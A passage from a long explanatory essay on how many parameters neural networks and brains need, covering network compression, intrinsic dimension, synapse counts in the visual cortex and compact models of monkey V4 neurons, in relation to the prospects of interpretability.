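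Ryan accepted the plan as reasonable but insisted that "short" and "sparse" don't mean small in absolute terms. He proposed testing progress by replacing parts of a network with explanations that people can understand, then checking whether the result performs as well as a network trained with more than 75% of the original computing power. He bet that minor changes to sparse autoencoders would not achieve this. In 2024, he guessed that ambitious interpretability built up from parts had about a 5% chance of fully succeeding before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps a 10% chance before AI makes humans obsolete. He still considered the research a decent bet.

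### Whether people could understand the parts

A description of a network's parts, however long or short, is useful only if people can understand those parts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "alien concepts" for concepts a network uses that nobody could translate into human terms. If a network relies heavily on such concepts, even a perfect decomposition would leave people with parts they can't understand.

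Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite hope explanatory optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they offer no arguments that it is, and they leave the complexity class for others to define. Even if the weak version is true, Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about edge cases remains.

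Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect some structure inside networks. Training data inherit regularities from the world, such as the equation that gives an ideal pendulum's position at every moment from its starting conditions. A network that generalises must have learned or approximated some of these regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match the steps of the network's computation as well as its outputs, since two different algorithms can give the same answers. But the argument from regularities supports only the claim that there is structure to find, and a regularity can be compressible and still be very hard for a person to grasp.

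*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay in defence of today's networks, attributes the difficulty of interpreting them to the data they learn from. It argues that any other kind of model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 does would be just as hard to interpret at first. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's point that the complexity comes from the world, but the essay is far more hopeful. It compares the networks to Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which must have looked hopeless to some astronomers in 1600 but which Johannes Kepler used to discover his laws. The planets follow a few short laws, though, while a network trained on all human text also has to store countless separate facts, which no discovery like Kepler's would make unnecessary.

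## How few parameters vision and other tasks need

Lillicrap and Kording estimate that ImageNet takes at least about 100,000 parameters, but a minimum like this is hard to establish. Training a network with N parameters to a certain accuracy shows that N parameters are enough. No experiment can show that fewer would fail, because a different architecture or a better training method might succeed. A trained network's parameter count is therefore only an upper bound on what the task needs, and for image recognition the early bounds were very loose.

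### From AlexNet to SqueezeNet

AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard method of image recognition in 2012, has about 60 million parameters and takes up 240 megabytes. It sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and its first choice is right 57.2% of the time. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) reached 57.5% with 1,248,424 parameters, or 4.8 megabytes.

Both networks are convolutional, so they apply small filters of weights at every position in the image. Each filter produces one channel, a map of its outputs, which the next layer takes as input. A layer that takes 96 channels and applies 128 filters, each covering a patch of 3 × 3 positions, has 96 × 128 × 9 weights and 128 constants, or 110,720 parameters. SqueezeNet uses two steps instead. First, 16 filters that each cover a single position reduce the 96 channels to 16. Then 64 more single-position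 filters and 64 filters of 3 × 3 take only those 16 channels as input. The two steps also produce 128 channels but have only 11,920 parameters in total. SqueezeNet also omits the large fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, which hold more than 90% of AlexNet's parameters.

Networks with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in accuracy. Iandola and colleagues gave SqueezeNet connections that carry a module's input past the module and add it to the output. These connections have no weights, yet they raised accuracy from 57.5% to 60.4%. Han and other collaborators later gained 4.3 percentage points over the original SqueezeNet by changing only how they trained it.

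### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network. The usual procedure is to set every parameter below a certain size to zero, then train the remaining ones further to compensate, often repeating both steps. Pruning cut AlexNet from 240 to 27 megabytes without loss of accuracy.

Quantisation keeps the parameters but stores them less precisely. One method groups weights with similar values, gives each group a single shared value, and stores only the group's number for each weight. With 64 groups, that number takes 6 bits instead of 32. Deep Compression, a method by Song Han and colleagues, combines pruning and quantisation with a code that gives common values shorter codewords. It shrank AlexNet to 6.9 megabytes, which is still larger than an uncompressed SqueezeNet. When Iandola and colleagues applied it to SqueezeNet, 421,098 parameters remained,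 the file shrank to 0.47 megabytes, and accuracy was again 57.5%. George, Nishankar and colleagues (2026) warn in *UtVAA* that compression often makes a network less accurate.

In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large teacher network gives to every possible answer. For a photograph of a husky, the teacher might give 70% to "husky", 25% to "malamute" and almost nothing to "teapot". The student learns from these probabilities which categories look alike, which it could not learn from the label "husky" alone. A small network can often reach higher accuracy this way than by training only on the labels.

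### Smaller networks since 2016

VGG16, a large network from 2014, has 138 million parameters and reaches 71% accuracy on ImageNet, according to Wu's *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019). STResNet-tiny now reaches 71.6% with fewer than 4 million parameters, according to *CompressNAS* (2025). The smallest model in *ReGLA* (2026), in the class of networks with about 3 million parameters, reaches 76.4% without distillation. A larger version reaches 80.85% with about 10 million.

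Results on ImageNet with fewer than a million parameters are rarer. George and colleagues built a network with 204,670 parameters, but they tested it on smaller image datasets. *CompressNAS* also describes STResNet-pico, which has 620,000 parameters and is over 7 percentage points more accurate than the older MobileNetV1-0.25. Google's engineers originally reported 50.6% accuracy for MobileNetV1-0.25, so STResNet-pico probably scores around 57 or 58%, which would match AlexNet with half as many parameters as SqueezeNet.

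*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyVision, a network based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. Separate pathways respond to spots that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, and three further stages process the result, some of them applying the same weights twice. On the MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, FlyVision reached 99.34% accuracy with 80,608 parameters. ResNet18, a standard network with 11.2 million parameters, reached 99.22% when trained from scratch and 99.38% when first trained on ImageNet. FlyVision's lead over the ResNet18 trained from scratch is 12 images, which is too few to matter, but it matched ResNet18 with about 139 times fewer parameters.

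FlyVision scored lower than ResNet18 on harder tasks. With 81,408 parameters, it scored 78.03% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while ResNet18 scored 83.44%. Its best ImageNet version, which has 3.7 million parameters, scored 66.53%, compared with 69.25% for ResNet18.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 57.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 1.25 million | 57.5% |
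| SqueezeNet with added connections | 1.25 million | 60.4% |
| FlyVision Base | 1.84 million | 60.8% |
| ReGLA-T | about 3 million | 76.4% |
| FlyVision Large, best version | 3.74 million | 66.5% |
| STResNet-tiny | under 4 million | 71.6% |
| ReGLA-M | about 10 million | 80.85% |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 million | 69.25% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 71% |

FlyVision uses few parameters compared with ResNet18, but SqueezeNet scored within half a point of FlyVision Base in 2016 with a third fewer parameters. It is unclear how much the fly's wiring contributes. Li, Yamauchi and colleagues leave testing the components separately at equal parameter counts to future work, and their code is not public. FlyVision Large also does about four times as much computation per ImageNet photograph as ResNet18, partly because it uses some weights more than once.

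The networks in the table differ in training as well as architecture. FlyVision trained for 90 passes through the data, while most of the ReGLA networks trained for 300. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) shows how much training can change the gap between two architectures. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3-Small beat its successor MobileNetV4-Conv-S by 2.55 points when both trained from scratch, but by only 0.16 points, which could be chance, when both started from weights already trained on other images.

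### Training in a random subspace

Pruning finds out which parameters a trained network can do without. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many independent numbers training has to adjust in the first place. They wrote the network's D parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a random table of D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training changes only z, while θ₀ and P stay fixed. Each number in z therefore moves all the parameters at once, in a random direction. They repeated the training with larger and larger d, and defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way.

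Their toy example has 1,000 parameters. The first 100 must add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on, for a total of ten conditions. The solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions, because one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any condition. In ordinary space, a line and a plane in random positions almost always meet, while two lines almost always miss each other. Similarly, a random subspace almost always meets the solutions if its dimension plus theirs is at least 1,000. Ten random directions are therefore enough, and the intrinsic dimension is 10.

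A fully connected network with 199,210 parameters trained on MNIST had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Someone who has the code and the random seeds that generate θ₀ and P needs only those 750 numbers to rebuild the network, so storing it takes 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues then measured 20 such networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every extra parameter added another direction in which the solution could move without getting worse.

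The 90% threshold makes these numbers look better than they are, because a network that gets about 90% of MNIST digits right is poor by modern standards. But when Li, Farkhoor and colleagues used a stricter threshold, requiring performance indistinguishable from the baseline, the measured dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, have since defined intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under this definition, any bounded set of solutions has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of parameters. For example, if the solutions form a disc in a plane, a random line may miss the disc however large it is, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest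 accepting a small chance of missing the solutions in practice, or counting near-solutions as solutions, as the 90% threshold already does.

### Is there a floor for ImageNet?

Lillicrap and Kording wrote that networks trained on ImageNet "cannot readily be compressed to fewer than about 100k free parameters". They cite three works for this, but one of them, the intrinsic dimension paper, does not support the number. There, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues tried to measure the intrinsic dimension of SqueezeNet on ImageNet and concluded only that it was above 500,000. With 500,000 random directions the network reached 34.34% accuracy, below the threshold of about 50%, which was based on the 55.5% that ordinary training reached.

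Pruned SqueezeNet, which has the same architecture, reaches 57.5% with 421,098 parameters, so the earlier result doesn't establish a minimum of 500,000 either. The pruned network's description must also record which parameters remain, but this takes at most about 1.15 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 32-bit numbers, which keeps the total below 500,000. Pruning can choose directions that suit the trained network, while random subspace training uses random ones, so an intrinsic dimension is also only an upper bound on the number of parameters needed.

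A minimum parameter count also means little without a stated accuracy, and Lillicrap and Kording do not give one. A network that always answers "accordion" needs hardly any parameters and is right about 0.1% of the time. The results above show that a few hundred thousand parameters are enough to match AlexNet's accuracy, which is still several times Lillicrap and Kording's figure. For now, 100,000 is a plausible guess at how far compression might go. That would be 100 parameters for each of the 1,000 categories. The last layer of pruned SqueezeNet, which turns the final channels into category scores, has 103,400 parameters by itself. But a different design could make that layer smaller, and nobody has proved that the task needs 100,000 parameters.

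### What makes a task need more parameters

The intrinsic dimensions that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues measured on different tasks range from 4 to more than 500,000.

| Task | Network's parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
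| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Playing the video game Pong from the screen | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The random labels give the best support for Lillicrap and Kording's view that arbitrary facts make a network large. The images are the same as in ordinary MNIST, but no rule connects them with their labels, so the network has to memorise 50,000 separate facts. This raised the intrinsic dimension from 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 numbers per label. At 32 bits each, those numbers take about 6.1 million bits, far more than the labels need. A random choice among ten digits takes 3.32 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits.

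Intrinsic dimension also depends on how well the architecture fits the data. A convolutional network uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every MNIST image in the same random way, the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400. The intrinsic dimension of the fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, stayed at 750.

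A narrow task may need few parameters. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network with 290,000 parameters that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants with 99.52% accuracy. It slightly outperformed six general-purpose networks that had 2.5 to 4.9 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to solve a physics problem did as well when training was restricted to ten random directions in parameter space as when it could adjust every parameter freely, though the restricted training took longer.

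Higher accuracy usually takes more parameters, and the last few percentage points take many more. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet needed between 1,000 and 2,000 random directions to reach 90% of a simple convolutional network's accuracy. To reach 90% of its own, much higher accuracy, it needed between 20,000 and 50,000. This would make sense if the easy images follow a few common patterns and the rest are many different exceptions. But adding parameters can also stop helping. Iandola and colleagues widened SqueezeNet's narrow layers until the file reached 19 megabytes, which raised the share of photographs with the right label among its top five predictions from 80.3% to 86.0%. Widening the layers further brought no improvement.

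The largest networks do many different tasks. DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in August 2025, has about 7 billion parameters and supplies features for tasks such as classifying photographs and estimating depth. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their leading models. A model that has to store facts about almost everything presumably needs far more parameters than one that classifies photographs, but these counts are weak evidence of how many, because developers also choose large networks for being easier to train. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues suggest that they are easier to train because solutions take up more of the available dimensions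 in a larger network.

### Why a small network can still be unreadable

Lillicrap and Kording point out that researchers have not managed to put even networks for MNIST, an almost trivial task, into a form that people can read. The 750 numbers from random subspace training would not help. Each one changes all 199,210 weights slightly in a random direction, so none of them stands for a stroke, a digit or anything else.

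Designs that save parameters can make the remaining ones harder to interpret. SqueezeNet compresses many channels into a few, which probably makes unrelated features share channels. FlyVision applies some of its weights twice to each image, so interpreting it means working out what those weights do each time.

Balancing a pole on a cart is the clearest case, since it takes only four numbers. An engineer can do it using a formula with four numbers that multiply the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is tipping. Anyone can see from the formula how hard the cart will push when the pole leans left. The four numbers that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues found also balance the pole, but each one shifts all 562 weights of a network at once, and nobody could tell from them which way the cart will move.

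## How the counts compare with brains

Among vision networks, SqueezeNet has 1.25 million parameters and DINOv3 has about 7 billion. The closest thing to a parameter in a brain is a synapse, because learning changes how strongly it passes signals from one neuron to another. The human visual cortex has trillions of synapses. Either seeing is a far bigger task than anything these networks do, or most of those synapses add little to a description of what the visual cortex computes.

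### Synapses in the visual cortex

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human visual area, but one can estimate the number by multiplying volume by density. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* gives the surface of V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, as about 1,470 square millimetres, its depth as 2.5 millimetres and its density as 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Those figures imply a volume of about 3,675 cubic millimetres and about 550 million neurons. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, which would give V1 about 2.4 trillion synapses.

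Electron microscopy gives lower counts. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in part of the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, and 0.49 in part of the temporal lobe. At those densities, V1 would have 1.5 to 1.8 trillion synapses. The true figure could be higher, because density varies between regions and a visual area had the highest density of the 20 regions in *A single-synapse resolution survey of PSD95-positive synapses in twenty human brain regions*. It could also be higher because the estimate uses a surface area of 1,470 square millimetres, which is closer to the usual figures for one hemisphere than for both.

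V1 is a small part of the visual cortex. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues examined the right hemisphere of one woman's brain in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013). V1 made up about 1.5% of the grey matter, while a largely visual zone at the back of the brain made up 22.9%. If synapses were as dense throughout that zone as in V1, it would have about 15 times as many, or 23 to 37 trillion.

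### Millidge's puzzle

In *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models*, Beren Millidge (2023) asked why image and audio networks work so well with so few parameters. The original version of the image generator Stable Diffusion has 890 million, and he thought it probably surpassed almost everyone's mental imagery. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech almost flawlessly with 1.6 billion. Millidge had estimated that the visual cortex has the equivalent of about 100 billion parameters, "if not more", and the auditory cortex slightly fewer, so the brain seemed to use about 100 times as many as the networks. For language, however, brains and networks seemed to need about the same number. Models with 1 to 10 billion parameters were clearly worse than people, and even GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not entirely matched them.

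If each synapse counts as a parameter, 100 billion is far too low, since V1 alone has at least 1.5 trillion synapses. V1 would then have about 1,700 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, and the whole visual zone more than 25,000 times as many.

Millidge offered five explanations, starting with the ones he found most plausible:

1. The visual cortex does much more than an image generator.
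2. The brain has to build a separate copy of each filter for every position in the visual field.
3. An image generator runs the same network many times to make one picture, which may save parameters.
4. Language models were already far better than people at language itself, so the fair comparison would be with much smaller ones.
5. Developers were training language models badly and could make them much smaller.

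He thought a hundredfold reduction in the size of language models was unlikely. But in his *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models* (2024), he concluded that language models had been so much larger than vision models mainly because they were badly trained. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, trained on far more text, had overtaken GPT-3, and the size gap between vision and language models had narrowed to perhaps a factor of ten.

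This explains why language models had looked so large compared with vision models, but it makes the brain harder to explain, because the brain now seems to use more parameters than networks do for language too. Millidge suggested that the brain uses its parameters less efficiently because it has poorer data, biological constraints on its architecture or a worse learning rule.

Commenters found the third and fourth explanations less convincing. One pointed out that other image generators reach similar quality in a single step. Another recalled research in which people predicted the next word of a text less accurately than even small language models. A third replied that a person playing a guessing game isn't reporting the predictions the brain makes internally, so the scores are hard to compare.

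### One filter in thousands of places

Weight sharing alone can account for a very large gap between parameter and synapse counts. A convolutional layer that applies 3 × 3 filters to 64 channels and produces 64 new ones has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. If its output has 56 × 56 positions, the network uses each weight 3,136 times per image. A brain cannot reuse a synapse at different positions, so it would need a separate connection for each use, or about 115.6 million in all.

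At 32 bits each, the shared weights take 1.2 million bits, and a list of all the separate connections would take 3.7 billion. The list is unnecessary because one copy of the filters and a very short instruction to repeat them at every position describe the larger layer completely.

Real copies would not be identical. Recording how each connection differs from the original would add 115.6 million bits even at one bit per connection, almost 100 times as many as the filters need. A description can leave out the differences if they are noise that doesn't affect what the animal sees, but not if the connections for each part of the visual field have learned something specific to that part, such as what the ground usually looks like.

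Millidge doubted that copying was the full explanation, because newer image models mostly use transformers, which rely much less on convolutions. A commenter answered that transformers share weights too, because they cut an image into patches and apply the same weights to each. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has 86.6 million parameters and usually handles 196 patches, so a brain that processed all the patches at once would need roughly 17 billion connections. Layers can also share weights with each other. Krishna Kumar (2025) made neighbouring blocks of ViT-B/16 share some of their weights, which removed 32.7% of the parameters. The modified model's accuracy on ImageNet was 81.47%, slightly above the original's 81.05%, with the same amount of computation.

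Language models apply the same weights to every word, so weight sharing alone doesn't distinguish them from vision models. But the brain can reuse the same synapses for each word, because words arrive one after another. It can't do this across the visual field, which arrives all at once, because neurons are too slow to process it patch by patch. We should therefore expect vision networks to have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses for vision, and the gap to be smaller for language. Millidge noticed this pattern in 2023.

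V1 has 300 to 400 times as many neurons as the retina, or as the relay station that carries the retina's signals to it, according to *The Afferent Visual Pathway*. If V1 consisted of one circuit repeated 3,136 times, its 1.5 to 2.4 trillion synapses would include only 480 to 770 million different ones, fewer than Stable Diffusion has parameters. The number of copies comes from the example, not from measurements of V1, and real circuits surely vary more than this. Still, copying on anything like this scale would account for most of the gap.

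### Other reasons for the gap

The visual cortex also has more to do. It combines the views from two eyes, follows moving objects and copes with the eyes' own movements. Commenters on Millidge's post added that brains evolved to interpret scenes rather than draw them, and that people are lenient with image generators. Someone who asks for four zombies and gets three hardly minds, but would think a language model stupid for the same mistake. Recognising objects is also a narrow task. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), the vision scientist said that training a network only to name objects won't produce the robust representations that the brain has. She also thought people overrate their own vision, which is blurry and lacks colour away from the centre of gaze. The visual cortex's wider range of tasks probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has built a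 network that does them all, so the size it would need is unknown.

A brain needs more neurons to see at finer resolution, but a network that shares its weights needs few extra parameters. In *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, Shi, Wu and colleagues ran smaller networks on the same image at several scales, without retraining them, and found that they could outperform larger ones. For comparison, mouse V1 has about 476,000 neurons per hemisphere, according to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, less than a thousandth of the human estimate. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, the networks that best predicted the responses of mouse neurons were fairly shallow, took low-resolution images and had trained without labels. But mice also do less with their eyes, so resolution doesn't explain the whole difference in neuron count.

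Noise may be another reason brains have so many synapses. A neuron's response to the same picture varies each time it is shown, and a brain can get a steadier signal by averaging many neurons. If their noise is independent, averaging n neurons reduces it by a factor of √n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 neurons. The extra neurons add synapses but compute nothing new. Neighbouring neurons share some of their noise, however, so averaging them helps less than this.

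Counting a synapse as one parameter is reasonable if the question is how much each can store. The light-hearted post *GPT-175bee* puts the recoverable information in a synapse's strength at about five bits, and notes that networks keep most of their performance with 8 or even 4 bits per parameter. But a synapse count can overstate the equivalent number of parameters, because two neurons can have several synapses between them where a network would have a single weight. It can also understate that number, because a neuron's branches process signals before the cell combines them, so one neuron may do the work of several artificial ones. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the neurobiologist Mac Shine, who says that neurons "are so much more than just nodes". It isn't clear which effect is larger.

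The remaining factor is the learning rule. Networks are usually trained by calculating how each weight affects the final result. If the brain cannot do this for every synapse, it may need more synapses to learn the same thing. A system may also need much more capacity while it learns than it does afterwards. Recent work on monkeys gives an example, although the system that learned was an artificial network.

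### Small models of single neurons

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues asked how large a network must be to predict one neuron's responses. They studied V4, an area in the middle of the visual system whose neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours. A single filter is enough to predict many neurons in the retina and V1, but not in V4, where the best models were networks with tens of millions of parameters. Abbasi-Asl and Yu had already tried compressed networks for V4 neurons in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (2020).

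The team's 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes recordings from electrodes in three macaques. The monkeys looked at a dot while images appeared for a tenth of a second each. The training data came from 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. The experiments ran in a closed loop. The team trained a group of networks on all the earlier sessions, searched 500,000 images for those on which the networks' predictions differed most, and showed these to the monkeys in the next session. Training on such images improves a model more than training on random ones, because at least some of the networks' predictions for them must be wrong.

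The large model had 60 million parameters. It passed features from the middle of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to the group of smaller networks and averaged their predictions. On new images, it explained about 60% of the variation in a typical neuron's responses, after a correction for noise, compared with 45% for ResNet50's features alone.

For each neuron, the team distilled this model into a much smaller network, using the model's predictions for 12 million images, and then pruned filters until accuracy began to fall. The resulting networks had about 5,000 times fewer parameters, or roughly 12,000 each, and still explained 55% of the variation. Small networks trained directly on the monkeys' responses explained only 11%. So a small network could represent the result, but learning it from the available data took a much larger one. If the same is true of brains, many of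 their synapses may be there for learning.

The small models also passed tests on real neurons. The team searched for the natural images that each model predicted would excite its neuron most. In later sessions, these images produced about 2.4 times the average response. The team also altered photographs so slightly that the changes were hard to see. Alterations meant to excite a neuron raised its response by 84% on average, and those meant to quieten the neuron lowered its response by 33%.

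The team worked out how one model responds to small dots. Four of its filters each detect one corner of a dot's curved outline. When the dot is small, their outputs land in the same place and add up to a strong signal. When it is large, the outputs land in different places, and two other filters, which respond to long edges, subtract from the total. A tiny dot produces too little activity for a strong response. The team confirmed that V4 contains real neurons that prefer dots, but whether these neurons use the same circuit has yet to be tested.

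This is the kind of explanation that Olah and Sharkey hope for. It identifies a few parts, describes what each one does, and predicts what happens when the dot grows. But it covers only one model's preference for dots of a certain size. About 40 of the 54 filters in the relevant layer could be removed without much effect on that preference. The preprint suggests that those filters have other functions, such as filtering out background textures.

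Cowley and colleagues also found that they could strongly compress models of neurons in V1 and in IT, an area near the end of the visual pathway that helps recognise objects, so small models aren't unique to V4.

### From one neuron to the whole visual system

A short description of each part doesn't guarantee a short description of the whole. A million separate models with 12,000 parameters each would have 12 billion parameters between them.

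The models have a lot in common, which reduces the number of weights needed to model many neurons together. In the preprint, their early layers contained similar filters, and they differed mostly in how they later combined those filters. The team built a joint model in which all the neurons shared the first three layers, and its accuracy stopped improving much beyond about 50 filters per layer. But the later stages remained separate, and each compact model ends with a 28 × 28 grid of weights. A million neurons would therefore need 784 million weights for this last step alone, unless many of the grids were shifted copies of one another. The predictions of two models typically had only about 11% of their variation in common, which suggests that V4 contains many different kinds of neuron. The complexity of V4 depends more on the number of kinds than on the size of any one model, and the study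 does not establish that number.

Even the large model left about 40% of the repeatable variation unexplained. The models also leave out motion, attention and the effects of what the monkey saw a moment earlier. However, Pecchia reports in *Small models, big insights into vision* that the team is extending them to video. Predicting how strongly one neuron fires is also much easier than recognising a zebra, which takes many neurons and whatever processes their signals.

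Cowley told reporters that if brains have simpler models and can still do more than AI systems, those systems could probably be smaller. That may be true, but the study compares two models of the same neurons and doesn't measure how simple the brain is. In Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), the neuroscientist Mitya Chklovskii, who was not involved in the study, said that AI systems need to do more than shrink to match a human brain. He gave the example of recognising a friend who has a suntan and a new haircut.

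### What genes can specify

One way to avoid the problems with counting synapses is to ask where the information in them could have come from. Some of it is innate and comes from the genome. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the whole genome takes about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

The genome holds far too little information to specify the brain synapse by synapse. The primary visual cortex (V1) alone has at least 250 synapses for every bit in the genome. Naming one of V1's 550 million neurons takes 29 bits, so a list that gave a partner for each of its 1.5 trillion synapses would be more than 7,000 times as long as the genome. Genes must therefore work through general rules, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", while experience and chance determine the details. The details due to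 chance make an exact description of a brain longer without making the brain more capable, just as the arbitrary order of neurons in a hidden layer does for a network.

The innate information about vision could be much smaller than the genome's 750 megabytes, because most of the genome has nothing to do with wiring the visual cortex. But 750 megabytes is 150 times the size of SqueezeNet's file, so this upper bound cannot show that people have to learn to see.

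The bound is also relevant to Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to describe the recipe instead of the finished system. A network's recipe can fit in 100 lines, but the brain's may be much longer, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to add to it. As text, 750 megabytes would fill 1,250 books of 300 pages. The part that guides brain development may be a small fraction of that and may follow simple principles, as they conjecture, but the size of the genome does not guarantee this.

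### What people learn about language

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi (2019) tried to measure learned information without counting synapses. They compared how uncertain a learner is about some aspect of English before learning it with how uncertain an adult is afterwards, and took the difference, in bits, as the amount learned.

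| Knowledge | Best estimate in bits | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words at 10 bits each |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 40,000 words at 300 bits each |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits each |
| Grammar | about 700 | choosing the right structures for sample sentences |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each word's meaning as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and calculated how precisely an adult must locate it. The result depends heavily on how many dimensions the space has and how much precision each one needs. Their estimates of the total range from about 0.8 million bits to about 40 million.

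Word meanings account for 96% of the best estimate and grammar for almost nothing. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that separate facts take up the space, not general principles. But the estimate for grammar assumes the learner already knows what kinds of structure are possible, and the estimate for meanings leaves out most of what people know about the things words refer to. For example, it may count knowing that "accordion" is close in meaning to "piano", but not knowing what an accordion looks like.

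A language model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up about 4,500 times as much space as Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 12.5 million bits. The model has also learned facts about the world and usually several languages, and its file size is only an upper bound on how much information it stores. The brain may likewise use far more than 12.5 million synapses to store 12.5 million bits.

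### What a child sees

Millidge thought that people and image generators learn from roughly similar amounts of visual data. He assumed that a person sees 10 images per second for 18 hours a day, or about 230 million a year. At that rate, a person would take about ten years to see 2 billion images, the number in Stable Diffusion's training set. He admitted that these assumptions were highly aggressive.

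A more cautious estimate counts fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. People make about three per second. A child who is awake for an average of 11 hours a day makes about 119,000 fixations daily, or 174 million by the age of four. That is about a twelfth of the number of images in Stable Diffusion's training set, but more than 100 times the 1.28 million photographs in the usual ImageNet training set. Networks go through the ImageNet photographs repeatedly, and 90 passes make 115 million views, about two-thirds of the child's total.

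The child's views are much less varied. Most show the same few rooms and people from slightly different angles, and if the child sees a new scene once a minute, four years contain only about a million scenes. The views also arrive in a continuous stream, so the child can pick up objects and watch them move, and hardly any are labeled. By either count, the child doesn't have vastly more images to learn from than a network does. The child has far fewer examples of language, since large models train on trillions of tokens and nobody could hear that many words in a lifetime.

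V1 has 1.5 trillion synapses, or more than 8,000 for each of a child's 174 million fixations, while AlexNet has about 47 parameters for each ImageNet photograph. This doesn't prove that experience leaves most synapses unspecified, because each fixation contains many bits and can adjust many synapses at once. But if V1 is full of near-copies of the same circuits, a child's experience has to determine far fewer independent values than there are synapses.

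## How many bits of information the weights hold

The weights of an artificial network, like the synapses in V1, may hold much less information than their number suggests. Researchers estimate the amount indirectly, in two ways. They estimate how much a network learned from its training labels by calculating the fewest bits needed to send those labels to someone who has the same learning program. To estimate how much a network could store, they make networks memorise random data until they can hold no more.

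### Paying for the weights

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the MDL principle to real image networks. As in the earlier example with 10,000 photographs, the receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so sending each label as one of ten equally likely digits takes about 199,000 bits.

Sending the weights first, as in the two-part code, takes far too many bits here. At 32 bits each, the weights of a good MNIST network take over 8.6 million bits. Even pruned and quantised, they take over 400,000.

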